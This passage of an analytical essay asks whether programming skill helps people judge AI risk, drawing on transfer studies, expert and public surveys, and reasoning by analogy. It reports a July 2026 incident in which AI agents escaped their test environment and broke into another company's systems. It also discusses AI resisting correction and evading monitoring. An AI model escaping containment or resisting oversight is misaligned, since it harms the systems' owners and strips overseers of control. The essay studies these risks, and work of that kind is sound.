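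Pea's work supports one part of the argument, that people imagine a listener inside the computer. But his beginners were writing programs, so some programming experience had not stopped them from doing this. The default strategy is also not the same as a belief, since a student can know there is nobody in the machine and still write instructions that only a person could follow. Asking people whether computers have minds would therefore be a poor way to find out who makes this mistake. Errors in a few lines of code also don't show how adults who have never written a program reason about AI.

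### Two years of programming lessons

If learning to program removes the superbug, students with two years of lessons should mostly not have it. In *A study of the development of programming ability and thinking skills*, Kurland, Pea and colleagues (1986) followed 15 students at a large city high school through their second year of programming. They compared them with 13 students who had stopped after one year and 16 who had never programmed, chosen to match in mathematics background, grades and school year. The second-year class had an excellent teacher and met for 40 minutes every school day, about 120 hours in total.

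Many of the students still had only a rudimentary understanding of programming at the end. Kurland and colleagues gave them short programs containing a line that would print a message if a certain condition held. The condition never held because of the order in which the computer carried out the instructions, so any student who predicted the message had lost track of that order. Few students predicted the full output correctly. On a separate test of Logo, a language designed for teaching, only five could follow the order of events through a short program. Some students had relied on a few good classmates for their code, and many worked by trial and error.

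One of the other tests measured something close to the habit that the 2014 commenter cared about. Students read driving directions written for somebody else and had to find and fix the faults. Some directions were ambiguous about which of two roads to take, and others left something out or gave a step at the wrong time. To notice such faults, a reader has to set aside what they already know and work out what the driver could learn from the words alone. Programmers need this skill constantly, because a computer follows only the instructions as written.

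The programming students were no better at finding ambiguous or incomplete directions. The second-year group found an average of 1.13 of the two ambiguous directions, and the students who had stopped after one year found 1.15. Of the four directions with missing information, the second-year group found 1.67 and the one-year group found 2.00. Students who had never programmed did about as well as either group.

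The results for planning and algebra were similar. In the planning test, students had to tell an imaginary robot how to tidy a classroom as quickly as possible, and programmers and non-programmers both improved slightly over the year. One algebra question looked almost like code: if A = B + 1, B = C + 10, C = D + 100 and D = 0, what is A? (C is 100, so B is 110 and A is 111.) Students who had spent a year keeping track of variables in six programming languages had no significant advantage on questions like this.

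The second-year students did do better on a task that resembled programming, designing a step-by-step procedure from a small set of permitted operations. Ten of the 14 used a counter, a number that tracks how many times something has happened, compared with 3 of 13 and 2 of 15 in the other groups. Seven second-year students produced a design with only a few flaws, compared with one student in the other groups, but only one second-year student's procedure would have worked. The students had learned particular tools in their lessons and recognised a place to use them, but they had not become more careful readers of directions.

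The study was small, and with groups of about 15 it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Kurland and colleagues also left open whether people who become really good at programming apply the skill elsewhere, since so few of their students had got that far. The results are therefore consistent with the view of the commenter who wanted programs of 10,000 or 50,000 lines.

But the study also suggests another reason good programmers might seem to be clear thinkers. Students who did well on reasoning and mathematics tests at the start of the year tended to do well in programming at the end. If people who already reason carefully are more likely to succeed at programming and stay with it, many programmers will be careful thinkers even if programming taught them only how to program. Someone who has met impressive programmers and unimpressive non-programmers can't tell from that experience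 which explanation is right.

### What 105 studies found

Combining many studies makes a moderate benefit easier to detect. *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming* (Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros, 2018) combined 105 studies in which some students learned to program and others did not. The studies ranged from pre-kindergarten to university and provided 539 comparisons of test performance.

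The tests had different scales, so the researchers converted each comparison into an effect size, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average. If the programming group averages 55 points, the other group averages 50, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5. If the standard deviation were 50, the same five-point difference would give an effect size of only 0.1.

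Scherer and colleagues found an average effect of 0.75 on tests of programming itself, which they call near transfer, and 0.47 on tests of other skills, which they call far transfer. The plausible range for far transfer was 0.35 to 0.59. The benefits were largest for creative thinking, mathematics and metacognition (monitoring and directing one's own thinking), smaller for spatial skills and reasoning, and smallest for literacy and other school subjects.

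This result supports teaching programming more than the high school study did. The tests of metacognition included tasks in which students had to check their own comprehension or evaluate a strategy, which is close to what the 2014 commenter had in mind. The result is also surprising, because reviews of chess lessons, music lessons and memory training have found little sign that they improve unrelated skills.

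With an effect of 0.47, the two groups' scores still overlap a great deal. If scores follow a bell curve, about 32% of the students who did not learn programming score higher than the average student who did. A randomly chosen student who learned programming will outscore a randomly chosen student who did not about 63% of the time. That is a worthwhile gain for a school, but it is much smaller than we would expect if programming were the only way to acquire the skill, because then hardly anyone in the other group should do well.

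The choice of comparison group matters even more for the claim that nothing else teaches these habits. In some studies the comparison students had their ordinary lessons, while in others they were trained in the skill being tested without any programming. One study compared children who learned Scratch, a language made of visual blocks, with children who practised reasoning directly. Scherer and colleagues found significantly smaller benefits when the comparison group had received such training. Part of the apparent benefit of programming therefore seems to come from being taught something relevant, which a teacher can do in other ways.

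Even the average of 0.47 may be too high, because studies published in journals reported larger effects than dissertations, conference papers and reports, as one would expect if disappointing results are harder to publish. Some studies also compared a whole class that was taught programming with another class, so a better teacher or keener pupils could account for some of the difference.

None of these tests measured the ability to judge an argument about AI, as a defender of the programming requirement could point out, so the 0.47 does not measure that ability. The researchers explain their results with a century-old theory of learning, which holds that a skill carries over to a new task to the extent that the two tasks share elements. Finding out that "customer" means two things in a program does have something in common with finding out that "goal" means two things in an argument. But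 students in a philosophy seminar or a contract law class also look for double meanings, and they work with sentences rather than code, as people do when they judge arguments about AI risk.

### Speaking the language of a field

Someone who has the right habits of thought but has never trained a model might still acquire what the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call "interactional expertise", which is fluency in the language of a field without the ability to practise it. A journalist who has covered AI laboratories for ten years may be able to follow a dispute between two researchers, ask the question that both have avoided and notice when an answer makes no sense, even though the journalist could not do either researcher's job.

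An examiner could test for this fluency by sending the same questions to the journalist and to a researcher who trains models, then asking other researchers to guess who wrote which answers. The questions would have to call for judgement, because anyone can look up a definition. The examiner might describe a model that behaves well in every test and badly after release, and ask what to check first. The examiner would also have to keep both candidates from using chatbots, which can write a convincing answer for either.

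If the judges did no better than chance, the journalist would have shown enough understanding of the field's ideas to discuss them with specialists. This would count strongly against the view that only people who build AI can understand what its builders say. It would not show that the journalist could train a model. It also would not show that the specialists are right, because a person who learns to talk like the members of a field may pick up their mistakes too. This matters for AI risk because researchers disagree about systems that nobody has built yet, so two people who became fluent at different laboratories could come away with opposite opinions.

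This kind of fluency also takes years of conversation with specialists, and most citizens will never have it. The hospital manager can learn in an hour that a trained model has no list of rules to correct, but cannot learn in that time to judge how well an experiment supports a claim about future systems. The manager has to rely on experts for that judgment, and the experts disagree.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

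The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Someone who doesn't know enough to settle the question directly may also be unable to tell which expert is the better guide. Goldman proposed comparing the two experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each one, what qualified people think of their competence, their interests and biases, and how often they have been right before.

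A self-described layperson raised this difficulty in an online discussion of a proposal to shut down AI development. Some prominent AI researchers seemed to say the risk was basically zero, while others were very worried. Any argument that might convince the layperson had already failed to convince someone who knew much more. So the layperson wanted the disagreement explained before supporting anything as drastic as a shutdown.

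A reader can sometimes see that an argument fails without knowing the subject. For example, some people have argued that machines can't reach human-level intelligence because certain theorems show that no learning method is best for every possible problem. A reader who can't follow the proofs can still see that human intelligence exists even though humans aren't best at every possible problem either. A machine wouldn't need to be best at all of them to be dangerous. Others have argued that AI will be safe because it will have to obey the law, and a reader needs no technical knowledge to ask what would make it do so.

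Catching a bad argument doesn't settle the main question, though, since both sides make some. When the remaining arguments all sound reasonable, a layperson can check whether each expert answers the other's strongest point. If one researcher says that engineers will correct a faulty system and another says that a capable system would resist correction, the first has to explain why it wouldn't resist or why resistance would fail. This check favours quick debaters, so it works better with written exchanges, where slower thinkers have time to find a reply.

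Counting experts is easier, but it gives a layperson weaker evidence than it seems to. If ten researchers reached a conclusion separately, their agreement is much better evidence than if nine of them took it from the tenth. An outsider usually can't see who persuaded whom. Some AI researchers on both sides, worried and unworried, have worked together for years, read the same essays or learned from the same teachers.

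A layperson can't use credentials to decide between the two sides either, since each includes some of the best-known people in AI. Years of training models make someone an expert on how today's models behave, but whether a much more capable system would resist correction also depends on claims about goals and reasoning that no experiment has yet settled. One participant in the discussion thought the two sides disagree mainly because these arguments are philosophical, and philosophers often disagree for centuries.

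A person can have a selfish reason to believe something true, so a motive for holding an opinion about AI doesn't show that the opinion is false. An engineer whose salary depends on building more powerful models has a reason to believe that they are safe, and someone who raises money to prevent an AI catastrophe has a reason to believe that one is likely. Two people could correctly identify these biases in each other without discussing AI itself. These motives do justify extra care with claims that nobody else can check, such as a company's account of its own unpublished tests.

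Track records would be more useful if experts had made more predictions that anyone could check. A layperson can find out who expected language models to stay clumsy and who expected them to improve quickly, and can give more weight to those who were right. But being right about how fast machines improve doesn't make someone right about what a very capable machine would do. A person could expect rapid progress and also expect it to turn out well. Nobody can have a record of correctly predicting human extinction, because no one would be alive to check the prediction.

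A layperson who goes through all this will probably reject some weak arguments and have a reason not to treat either side as obviously foolish. They will still be far from knowing who is right, but they may know enough to make some decisions. A voter who can't say whether the chance of catastrophe is 1% or 20% might want independent inspections of AI laboratories either way, but that uncertainty might leave them unsure about a shutdown. Learning to program would do little to narrow the range, because nearly all the experts who disagree can already program.

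### People who build software by asking for it

In 2014 it was fairly clear who could program, but now a person can describe a program in everyday English and have a language model write it. Feldman and Anderson (2024), in *Non-Expert Programmers in the Generative AI Future*, found several levels of skill among people who use code at work without being professional programmers. Some can write a program on their own, more can adapt code they have found, and still more can only run what somebody gives them and are stuck when it fails. A scientist who has learned which commands start an instrument may be in the last group.

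Feldman and Anderson tested 67 students with no programming experience at two American colleges in late 2023. The students saw examples of a program's intended inputs and outputs, and had to describe the program in words so that a model could write it. If the program was wrong, they could change their description and try again. The researchers used examples because, in earlier work, students who saw a task described in words had often just copied the description.

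The tasks came from introductory courses. An earlier experiment gave similar tasks to students who had completed such a course, and they did better than the students who had never programmed. One difficulty for non-programmers was technical communication. They don't necessarily describe a task in the words a professional would use, and the models had learned from code written by professionals.

Models have become much better at writing code since 2023, so the difficulties these students had are a poor guide to what a beginner can build today. The study also doesn't show how well such builders understand what they have made. The researchers wanted to focus on how the students wrote and revised their requests, so they checked the programs for them. Someone building a booking system for a restaurant has to judge without such help whether it works. Even experienced programmers may lose some understanding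 when AI writes code for them. Feldman and Anderson describe studies of a coding assistant in which programmers worked faster but understood their programs less well.

It is also uncertain whether asking a model to build software would teach the habits that the 2014 commenter valued. Suppose a model writes the online shop's invoicing program, and the bill for a present again goes to the friend who received it. The owner may realise that "customer" meant two people and rewrite the request, which is the lesson the traditional programmer learned. But the owner can also type "the wrong person got the bill", let the model fix the program, and never notice the ambiguity. A more capable model might have interpreted the original request correctly, leaving no mistake to learn from.

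Someone who learns this way may even have less reason to give up the superbug. Relying on a hidden mind to work out what they mean doesn't help beginners using a traditional programming language, but with a language model it often gets them what they wanted. The learner is then dealing with both a model that interprets requests and a program that still does only what its instructions specify.

To test whether the owner understood the difference, an examiner could ask what the shop program will do with a kind of order it has never handled, such as a present that two friends are paying for together. The owner could answer without reading any code, by working out which cases the request covered and which it left for the model to fill in. An owner who answers that the program will see what is fair and split the bill has made the same mistake as Pea's beginners, even if the program has run the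 shop for a year.

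## Surveys of people with and without technical training

Pollsters often ask people whether AI worries them but seldom ask how they think it works. The second question is more useful for judging whether people who cannot program can understand AI risk, because someone who pictures a different kind of machine can't follow an argument about trained models.

### How people think a chatbot works

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research put such questions to 2,301 US adults and published the full data. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), one scholar's analysis of the data, reports that 86% knew what chatbots do, which is to write text and answer questions. Far fewer knew how. Given four explanations of what happens when a chatbot replies, people chose as follows:

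- it looks up the exact answer in a database: 45%
- it guesses which words should come next, using patterns it has learned: 28%
- it follows a script of prewritten responses: 21%
- a human in the background writes each answer: 6%

The right answer is that a chatbot guesses the next words. Picking an explanation at random would be right 25% of the time, so the public did hardly better than chance. Nearly half of the respondents picked the database and very few picked the hidden human, which suggests that they weren't choosing at random. Many people seem to have a definite idea of a chatbot as something like a search engine. Regular use doesn't seem to correct this idea, since 27% of regular users got the answer right and 44% chose the database.

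The pollsters also asked how AI systems learn to write. Only 39% chose the right answer, that the systems read huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. These results give some support to the 2025 essay on software beliefs, which offered no evidence that the public holds those beliefs. About a third of the public apparently imagines something like the written spam filter, with rules that a programmer could find and correct.

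Mistakes like these would get in the way of the basic argument for AI risk. A database can't learn to "go to that spot" when its makers wanted the coin, so a listener who pictures a database has good reason to find the argument silly. The listener may be reasoning correctly but lacks a fact about training, which somebody could explain without teaching them to program. The poll doesn't show how many people would believe or remember the explanation.

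Multiple-choice questions are a crude test. Many chatbots can now search the web before they reply, and some people who chose the database may have been thinking of this. Others may have recognised the right answer without being able to explain it. In CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study based on interviews in the United States and India, people lacked words for how chatbots produce language and used "thinking" and "reading" instead. Someone who says that a chatbot "reads" could understand training well or badly.

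Only about half of the people in the Searchlight poll (51%) knew that AI systems make things up. When asked about "hallucinations", the usual name for this fault, 21% thought the AI creates images in its mind. People who never used chatbots did about as well on this question as people who did (52% and 49%).

People can hear a lot about AI without knowing how it works. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 US adults conducted for the Pew Research Center in February 2026. In it, 48% said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26% in 2022. When asked what technology first comes to mind, about three in ten named chatbots and only 8% named robots or science fiction. YouGov tested vocabulary in April 2026 and found that 34% of Americans, and 41% of those who use AI daily, could correctly identify "LLM", the abbreviation for large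 language model. A person could think first of chatbots and know what "LLM" means, yet still believe that a chatbot contains a database.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed elected county, city and township officials in 2022 and 2023. About half (52%) did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% did. The survey did not test their knowledge, so some officials who felt informed may have known less than some who did not.

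### What AI experts know about the argument

If technical skill gave people an understanding of AI risk, those who build AI should know the main ideas in the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people who had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or worked in the field for at least a year. Most invitees had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Respondents rated their familiarity with several terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

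One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the thesis behind the claim that a capable system would resist correction. Yet 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The figure was 58% for "scalable oversight", which means ways of checking and controlling systems more capable than people, and 33% for the "AI alignment problem", the challenge of making AI reliably pursue human values. By contrast, only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. (Field's abstract puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at 21%, but in the detailed results this is the share who knew it well or fairly well.)

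Someone can understand an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, but only 37% said they knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the term for this idea. Similarly, 43% were unfamiliar with the term "empirical risk minimization", which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on its training data. Many people who train models do roughly this every day. Field's results therefore show that many people build AI without having studied the literature on its risks, but not how many experts could follow the argument if it were explained in ordinary words. One would expect this lack of study if building a system and judging the argument are separate skills.

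The experts who knew the terms tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Experts more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Familiarity statistically explained only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

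Field suggests that scepticism among experts may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. That may be so, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI risk and learn its vocabulary. About 9% of the respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom had come through an AI safety fellowship. They knew the terms and were much firmer than the other respondents in rejecting the claim that people overstate the risks. Even a group this small can produce much of a weak correlation between knowing the vocabulary and worrying about AI risk.

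An experiment within the survey gives some evidence about which explanation is right. Field randomly assigned each expert one of four short passages to read. Three warned about powerful technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to show that the reading had an effect. The test was weak because only 87 people continued past this stage, about 22 for each passage, and reading a few pages is no substitute for reading the literature. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted responded, and those interested in AI safety may have been the most willing to do so.

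### The public is gloomier than the experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults and 1,013 experts who had written papers for, or presented at, AI conferences.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
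| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |

Experts were much more optimistic about AI in general than the public, but about as worried about inaccurate information and bias. Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than that it would regulate too much. Experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers, with 62% expecting AI to leave fewer jobs for them, compared with 33% of the public.

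None of these questions is about extinction or loss of control. An engineer who expects AI to improve medicine and the economy but puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% would probably still tell Pew that AI will have a positive effect. Field cites a survey of thousands of AI authors in which roughly 40% gave a catastrophic outcome a chance of more than 10%, though experts' forecasts can change with the wording of the question. The public's answers don't show much about their views on catastrophic risk either, since a person who expects harm over the next 20 years may be thinking of unemployment.

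The public has not become more optimistic about AI as it has used it more. According to Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical* (2026), the share of US adults who use chatbots rose from 33% to 49% in two years. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over 20 years and 40% expected a negative one. The expert answers date from 2024, and experts may have changed their minds since then as the systems improved.

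The two groups agree more closely about whether AI systems will ever be able to perceive and feel. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults in May 2024. The researchers' median estimate was a 1% chance that an AI system with these abilities already existed, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's medians were 5%, 30% and 60%. When Dreksler and colleagues combined the forecasts, they found no significant difference between the groups.

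But the two groups disagreed about what to do, despite their similar forecasts. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17% of the researchers. Two-thirds of the public wanted the government to regulate them immediately, while the researchers split almost evenly. Part of the gap between experts and the public may therefore come from how much risk people will accept, or how far they trust developers, rather than from what they expect the technology to do.

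Dreksler and colleagues also found that most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. The survey included no ability that a majority of researchers thought required subjective experience. Someone who thinks an AI must have feelings to do such work may also think it must have feelings to be dangerous. They may then wait for signs of anger or ambition before worrying, though the basic argument for AI risk requires neither.

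### Why these gaps don't show what programming does

Pew's comparison of experts with the public can't show whether programming changes people's views, because it doesn't separate people who can program from people who can't. Pew drew its experts from conferences that covered policy, social science and ethics as well as research and development, so some of them may never have written a program. The public sample represents all US adults, including programmers. Field's survey can't show this either, because everyone in it had training or experience in machine learning.

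Even if a survey separated programmers from everyone else, the two groups would also differ in income, sex, employer and exposure to AI, and any of these could affect their views of AI, a problem researchers call confounding. Suppose that 60% of people with high incomes are optimistic about AI and only 20% of everyone else, whether or not they can program, and that 80% of programmers have high incomes, compared with 20% of non-programmers. Then 52% of programmers (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%) and 28% of non-programmers (0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20%) will be optimistic, a gap of 24 points, even though learning to program changed nobody's mind.

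Pew's figures can be used to check whether sex confounds the comparison between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 22% of men and 12% of women among the public. If both groups had been half men and half women, about 50% of the experts and 17% of the public would have been positive, a gap of 33 points instead of 39. The larger share of men among the experts therefore explains only a small part of the gap.

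The remaining difference between people with and without technical training could have many causes besides technical knowledge. Experts' views vary by employer, for example. 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Both groups work on AI, so technical training alone can't explain the difference between them. People who expect AI to do good are also more likely to make a career of it, so optimism may lead to expertise rather than the reverse.

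Young adults seem to know more about AI than older adults, but they are more likely to call it bad for society. In the Searchlight poll, Generation Z was the most likely to know how AI learns to write, and YouGov found that 60% of Generation Z could identify "LLM", compared with 18% of Baby Boomers. But in October 2026, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported a national poll in which 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over. These results don't show that knowledge makes people pessimistic, because young people are also at the start of their working lives and may fear for their jobs. But the results cast doubt on the idea that experts are optimistic because they know more.

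Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials and found that those with more schooling were both more optimistic that AI would help innovation and more worried about surveillance.

To find out how learning to program affects people's views of AI, researchers could offer a programming course to a few hundred volunteers, randomly choose who takes it first, and survey everyone when the first group finishes. Random assignment would make the two groups roughly equal in income, sex and prior enthusiasm. The survey would have to test how well people understand AI risk as well as how much they worry about it.

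### Polls before and after the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their controlled environment during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that neither company knew about it at first. The incident resembled a scenario that people worried about AI risk had long described, so it might have changed public opinion, but the polls can't show whether it did.

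Reuters and the polling company Ipsos came closest to measuring a change. In March they began asking Americans whether AI was having a negative impact on society. In August, 36% said it was. The figure rose to 39%, the highest so far, in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. Both polls came after the break-in, but without the exact figures from before July, it is unclear whether the increase was large.

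The three-point rise from August to September may be due to chance, which could easily produce a difference of that size if the August sample was about as large as September's. If the rise was real, news in September may have contributed to it. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic publicly resigned over the danger of human extinction, and 69% of the people polled said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

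A poll's publication date can also mislead readers about when opinion changed. *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly* (Tangermann, 2026) reported on August 21 that scepticism about AI had passed a symbolic threshold for the first time in a Pew poll. This may not be a reaction to the break-in a month earlier. Pew published its February survey only in June, so a poll that appears in August may record what people thought in the spring.

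Different pollsters' results are even harder to combine, because they ask different questions. These three all concern AI's effect on society:

| Poll | Question | Negative | Positive | Other or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | Effect over the next 20 years | 40% | 16% | 44% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Effect now | 39% | 11% | 50% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | 1% |

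Negative answers rose from 40% in February to 57% in October, but nearly half of the people in the February poll took no side, compared with hardly anyone in October. Among those who took a side, the negative share fell from 71% to 58%. Concern seems to have risen or fallen depending on the calculation, and the difference in the questions could account for either result.

Answers to questions about extinction vary just as much. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, only 33% saw a high risk of extinction. The two results are compatible, since someone who puts the chance at 5% may find that very worrying without calling it high. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk, which suggests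 that political loyalty or trust also affects the answers.

The ABC/Post/Ipsos poll also found that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than saw a high risk of any other harm that The Pulse of NH lists. People may have had the Hugging Face incident in mind, but without results for the same question from before July, nobody can tell how many would have said this anyway. The same uncertainty applies to an AP-NORC poll in October, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

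Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials about AI a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and asked officials the same questions again in 2023. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%, and the share who expected it to be positive fell from 37% to 22%. The researchers could not rule out influences other than ChatGPT during that year.

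A similar before-and-after survey about Hugging Face would still measure only how concerned people were. A pollster who wanted to learn what people had understood would have to ask them why the agents broke in.

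## How an analogy carries an argument about AI, and when it fails

People who cannot examine an AI system often reason about it by comparing it with something familiar. One writer argues that because humans decide what happens to chimpanzees, a cleverer machine might decide what happens to humans. Another replies that nobody has ever lost control of a toaster. People who cannot program can test these comparisons, but doing so requires some idea of what makes a comparison good evidence. Psychologists and philosophers have long studied this question, mostly with examples from science.

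### What people carry over from one thing to another

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner distinguished attributes, which belong to a single thing, from relations, which hold between things. Being yellow is an attribute of the sun, while "revolves around" is a relation between a planet and the sun. When a teacher says that an atom is like the solar system, students should conclude that electrons revolve around the nucleus, not that the nucleus is yellow.

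Students don't carry over every relation either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planets, but only the difference in mass seems to belong in the comparison with the atom. Gentner argued that people prefer to carry over relations that are part of a connected system. The difference in mass, together with the attraction between the sun and a planet, determines which one orbits the other, while the difference in temperature plays no part.

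So the number of similarities is a poor guide to whether an analogy works. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to drive something else. Both also tend to be cylindrical, and they differ in colour, but neither fact affects the comparison. Someone who rejects the chimpanzee comparison because computers have no fur repeats the mistake about the yellow nucleus. The objection that chimpanzees did not build humans is much better, because it concerns a relation.

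Even a well-made analogy can lead to a false conclusion. Physicists later gave up the idea that electrons circle the nucleus like little planets.

People may also be bad at finding the right comparison. According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), early research suggested that people recall past cases more by surface features than by shared relations, though other researchers later disputed this. If the early research is right, a chatbot that apologises will remind people of a person sooner than of a trained spam filter, even though the chatbot acquired its behaviour more as the filter did than as a person does.

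### Flowing water and moving crowds

In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) tested whether people reason with analogies or only use them to describe conclusions they reached by other means. They studied electric circuits, which some people picture as water running through pipes and others as a crowd moving along corridors.

A battery drives current around a circuit, and a resistor holds it back. The current equals the voltage divided by the resistance, so a 6-volt battery and a 2-ohm resistor give 3 amps. Adding a second battery or resistor has a different effect depending on where it goes:

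| Circuit | Current | Picture that helps |
|---|---|---|
| One battery, one resistor | 3 amps | either |
| Second resistor after the first | 1.5 amps | either |
| Second resistor beside the first | 6 amps | crowd |
| Second battery in line with the first | 6 amps | either |
| Second battery beside the first | 3 amps | water |

In the water picture of electricity, a battery is a raised tank, and the pressure depends on the height of the water. Stacking one tank on another doubles the pressure, but a second tank at the same level only makes the water last longer. The crowd picture has no good equivalent for a battery, but in it a resistor is a gate, and two gates side by side let through twice as many people as one. People who think of water tend to see a resistor as an obstacle and expect two obstacles to reduce the flow, whether they are side by side or one after the other.

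In their first experiment, Gentner and Gentner asked 36 high school and college students who knew little physics to compare the current in these circuits. The students then reported how they had pictured electricity. Seven had consistently pictured flowing fluid and also understood how water behaves, while eight had consistently pictured moving objects. As predicted, the water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the moving-objects group did the reverse. With so few students, the pattern was only borderline statistically significant, and because they had chosen their own pictures, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

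In the second experiment, the researchers taught the analogies to 18 new people. One group read about a crowd of mice pushing through gates while a loudspeaker urged them on, and the others read about water driven by a pump or by a raised tank. In the crowd group, 93% of answers avoided the mistake of thinking that adding a second resistor in parallel reduces the current, compared with 63% in the water groups.

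The prediction about batteries failed. The people who had learned about tanks were expected to see that connecting a second battery in parallel with the first leaves the voltage unchanged, but only 40% of their answers were right. When Gentner and Gentner tested what these people knew about water, the group scored 35% on questions about the flow from tanks. They had carried their misunderstanding of water flow over to electricity.

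The same can happen with AI. The chimpanzee comparison works only if the listener knows why humans have power over chimpanzees. Someone who thinks it is because humans are crueller will reason correctly from that false premise and conclude that only a cruel machine could be dangerous.

### The premise that does the work

An argument by analogy about AI has this form, in which A is the AI system and B is the familiar thing:

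1. B has property C.
2. A resembles B in the respects that produce C.
3. So A has property C.

People can usually agree on the first premise, so the argument depends mainly on the second. Speakers often shorten that premise to "A is like B", which leaves out the part about what produces C.

Similarities between two things give little support to a conclusion if we don't know whether the things also share what the conclusion depends on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that other planets orbit the sun as the earth does, that several have moons, and that they turn on an axis. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they were inhabited too. The similarities were real, but Reid could not know whether those planets also had whatever allows life on earth. Nobody has found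 an acceptable general rule for working out how strongly a list of similarities supports a conclusion.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions. The known similarities must be causally connected with the property being inferred, and the new thing must not lack anything essential to that connection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the causal condition slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed 12 properties that lightning shares with electricity in the laboratory, such as its colour and its crooked path. Pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory, so he predicted that it would also attract lightning, although he knew of no cause that linked all these properties. He did not treat the list as proof, and called for an experiment to test the prediction.

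Pharmacologists have used analogy in the same way. In 1934 a researcher named Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, which scientists had seen only with morphine. The two drugs also had similar chemical structures. He guessed that meperidine would relieve pain, and tests on animals and then people showed that it did.

No such test is possible for an AI takeover, so the best substitute is to break the comparison into steps and look for evidence on each. It also helps to ask how much the speaker is claiming, because an analogy can show that a possibility deserves investigation, as Schaumann's did, but provide little evidence of how probable it is.

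### Humans and chimpanzees

In the argument from chimpanzees, humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are much better at bringing about the results they want. A future AI could be much better at this than humans, so it would control the fate of humans.

The first premise is true. Chimpanzees are stronger than people of the same size, so humans did not gain their power through muscle. People can also harm chimpanzees without hating them, as when they clear a forest where chimpanzees live to make farmland. A machine would therefore not need a strong body or a grudge to be dangerous, which answers two common doubts about AI risk.

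The second premise contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Step | Humans and chimpanzees | What must be true of AI | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater ability | People plan, invent and cooperate far better | It outdoes people at the practical skills that bring power | Results on long, messy tasks outside the laboratory |
| Ability becomes power | Took many generations of tools and shared knowledge | It can gain money, computers or helpers and keep them | Cases of systems gaining access that nobody gave them |
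| Conflicting goals | Many human aims leave chimpanzees out | Training gives it goals that leave people out | Experiments like the one with the coin, on stronger systems |
| No correction | Chimpanzees had no say in what humans became | People fail to notice or fix the problem in time | Tests of monitoring on systems that try to evade it |

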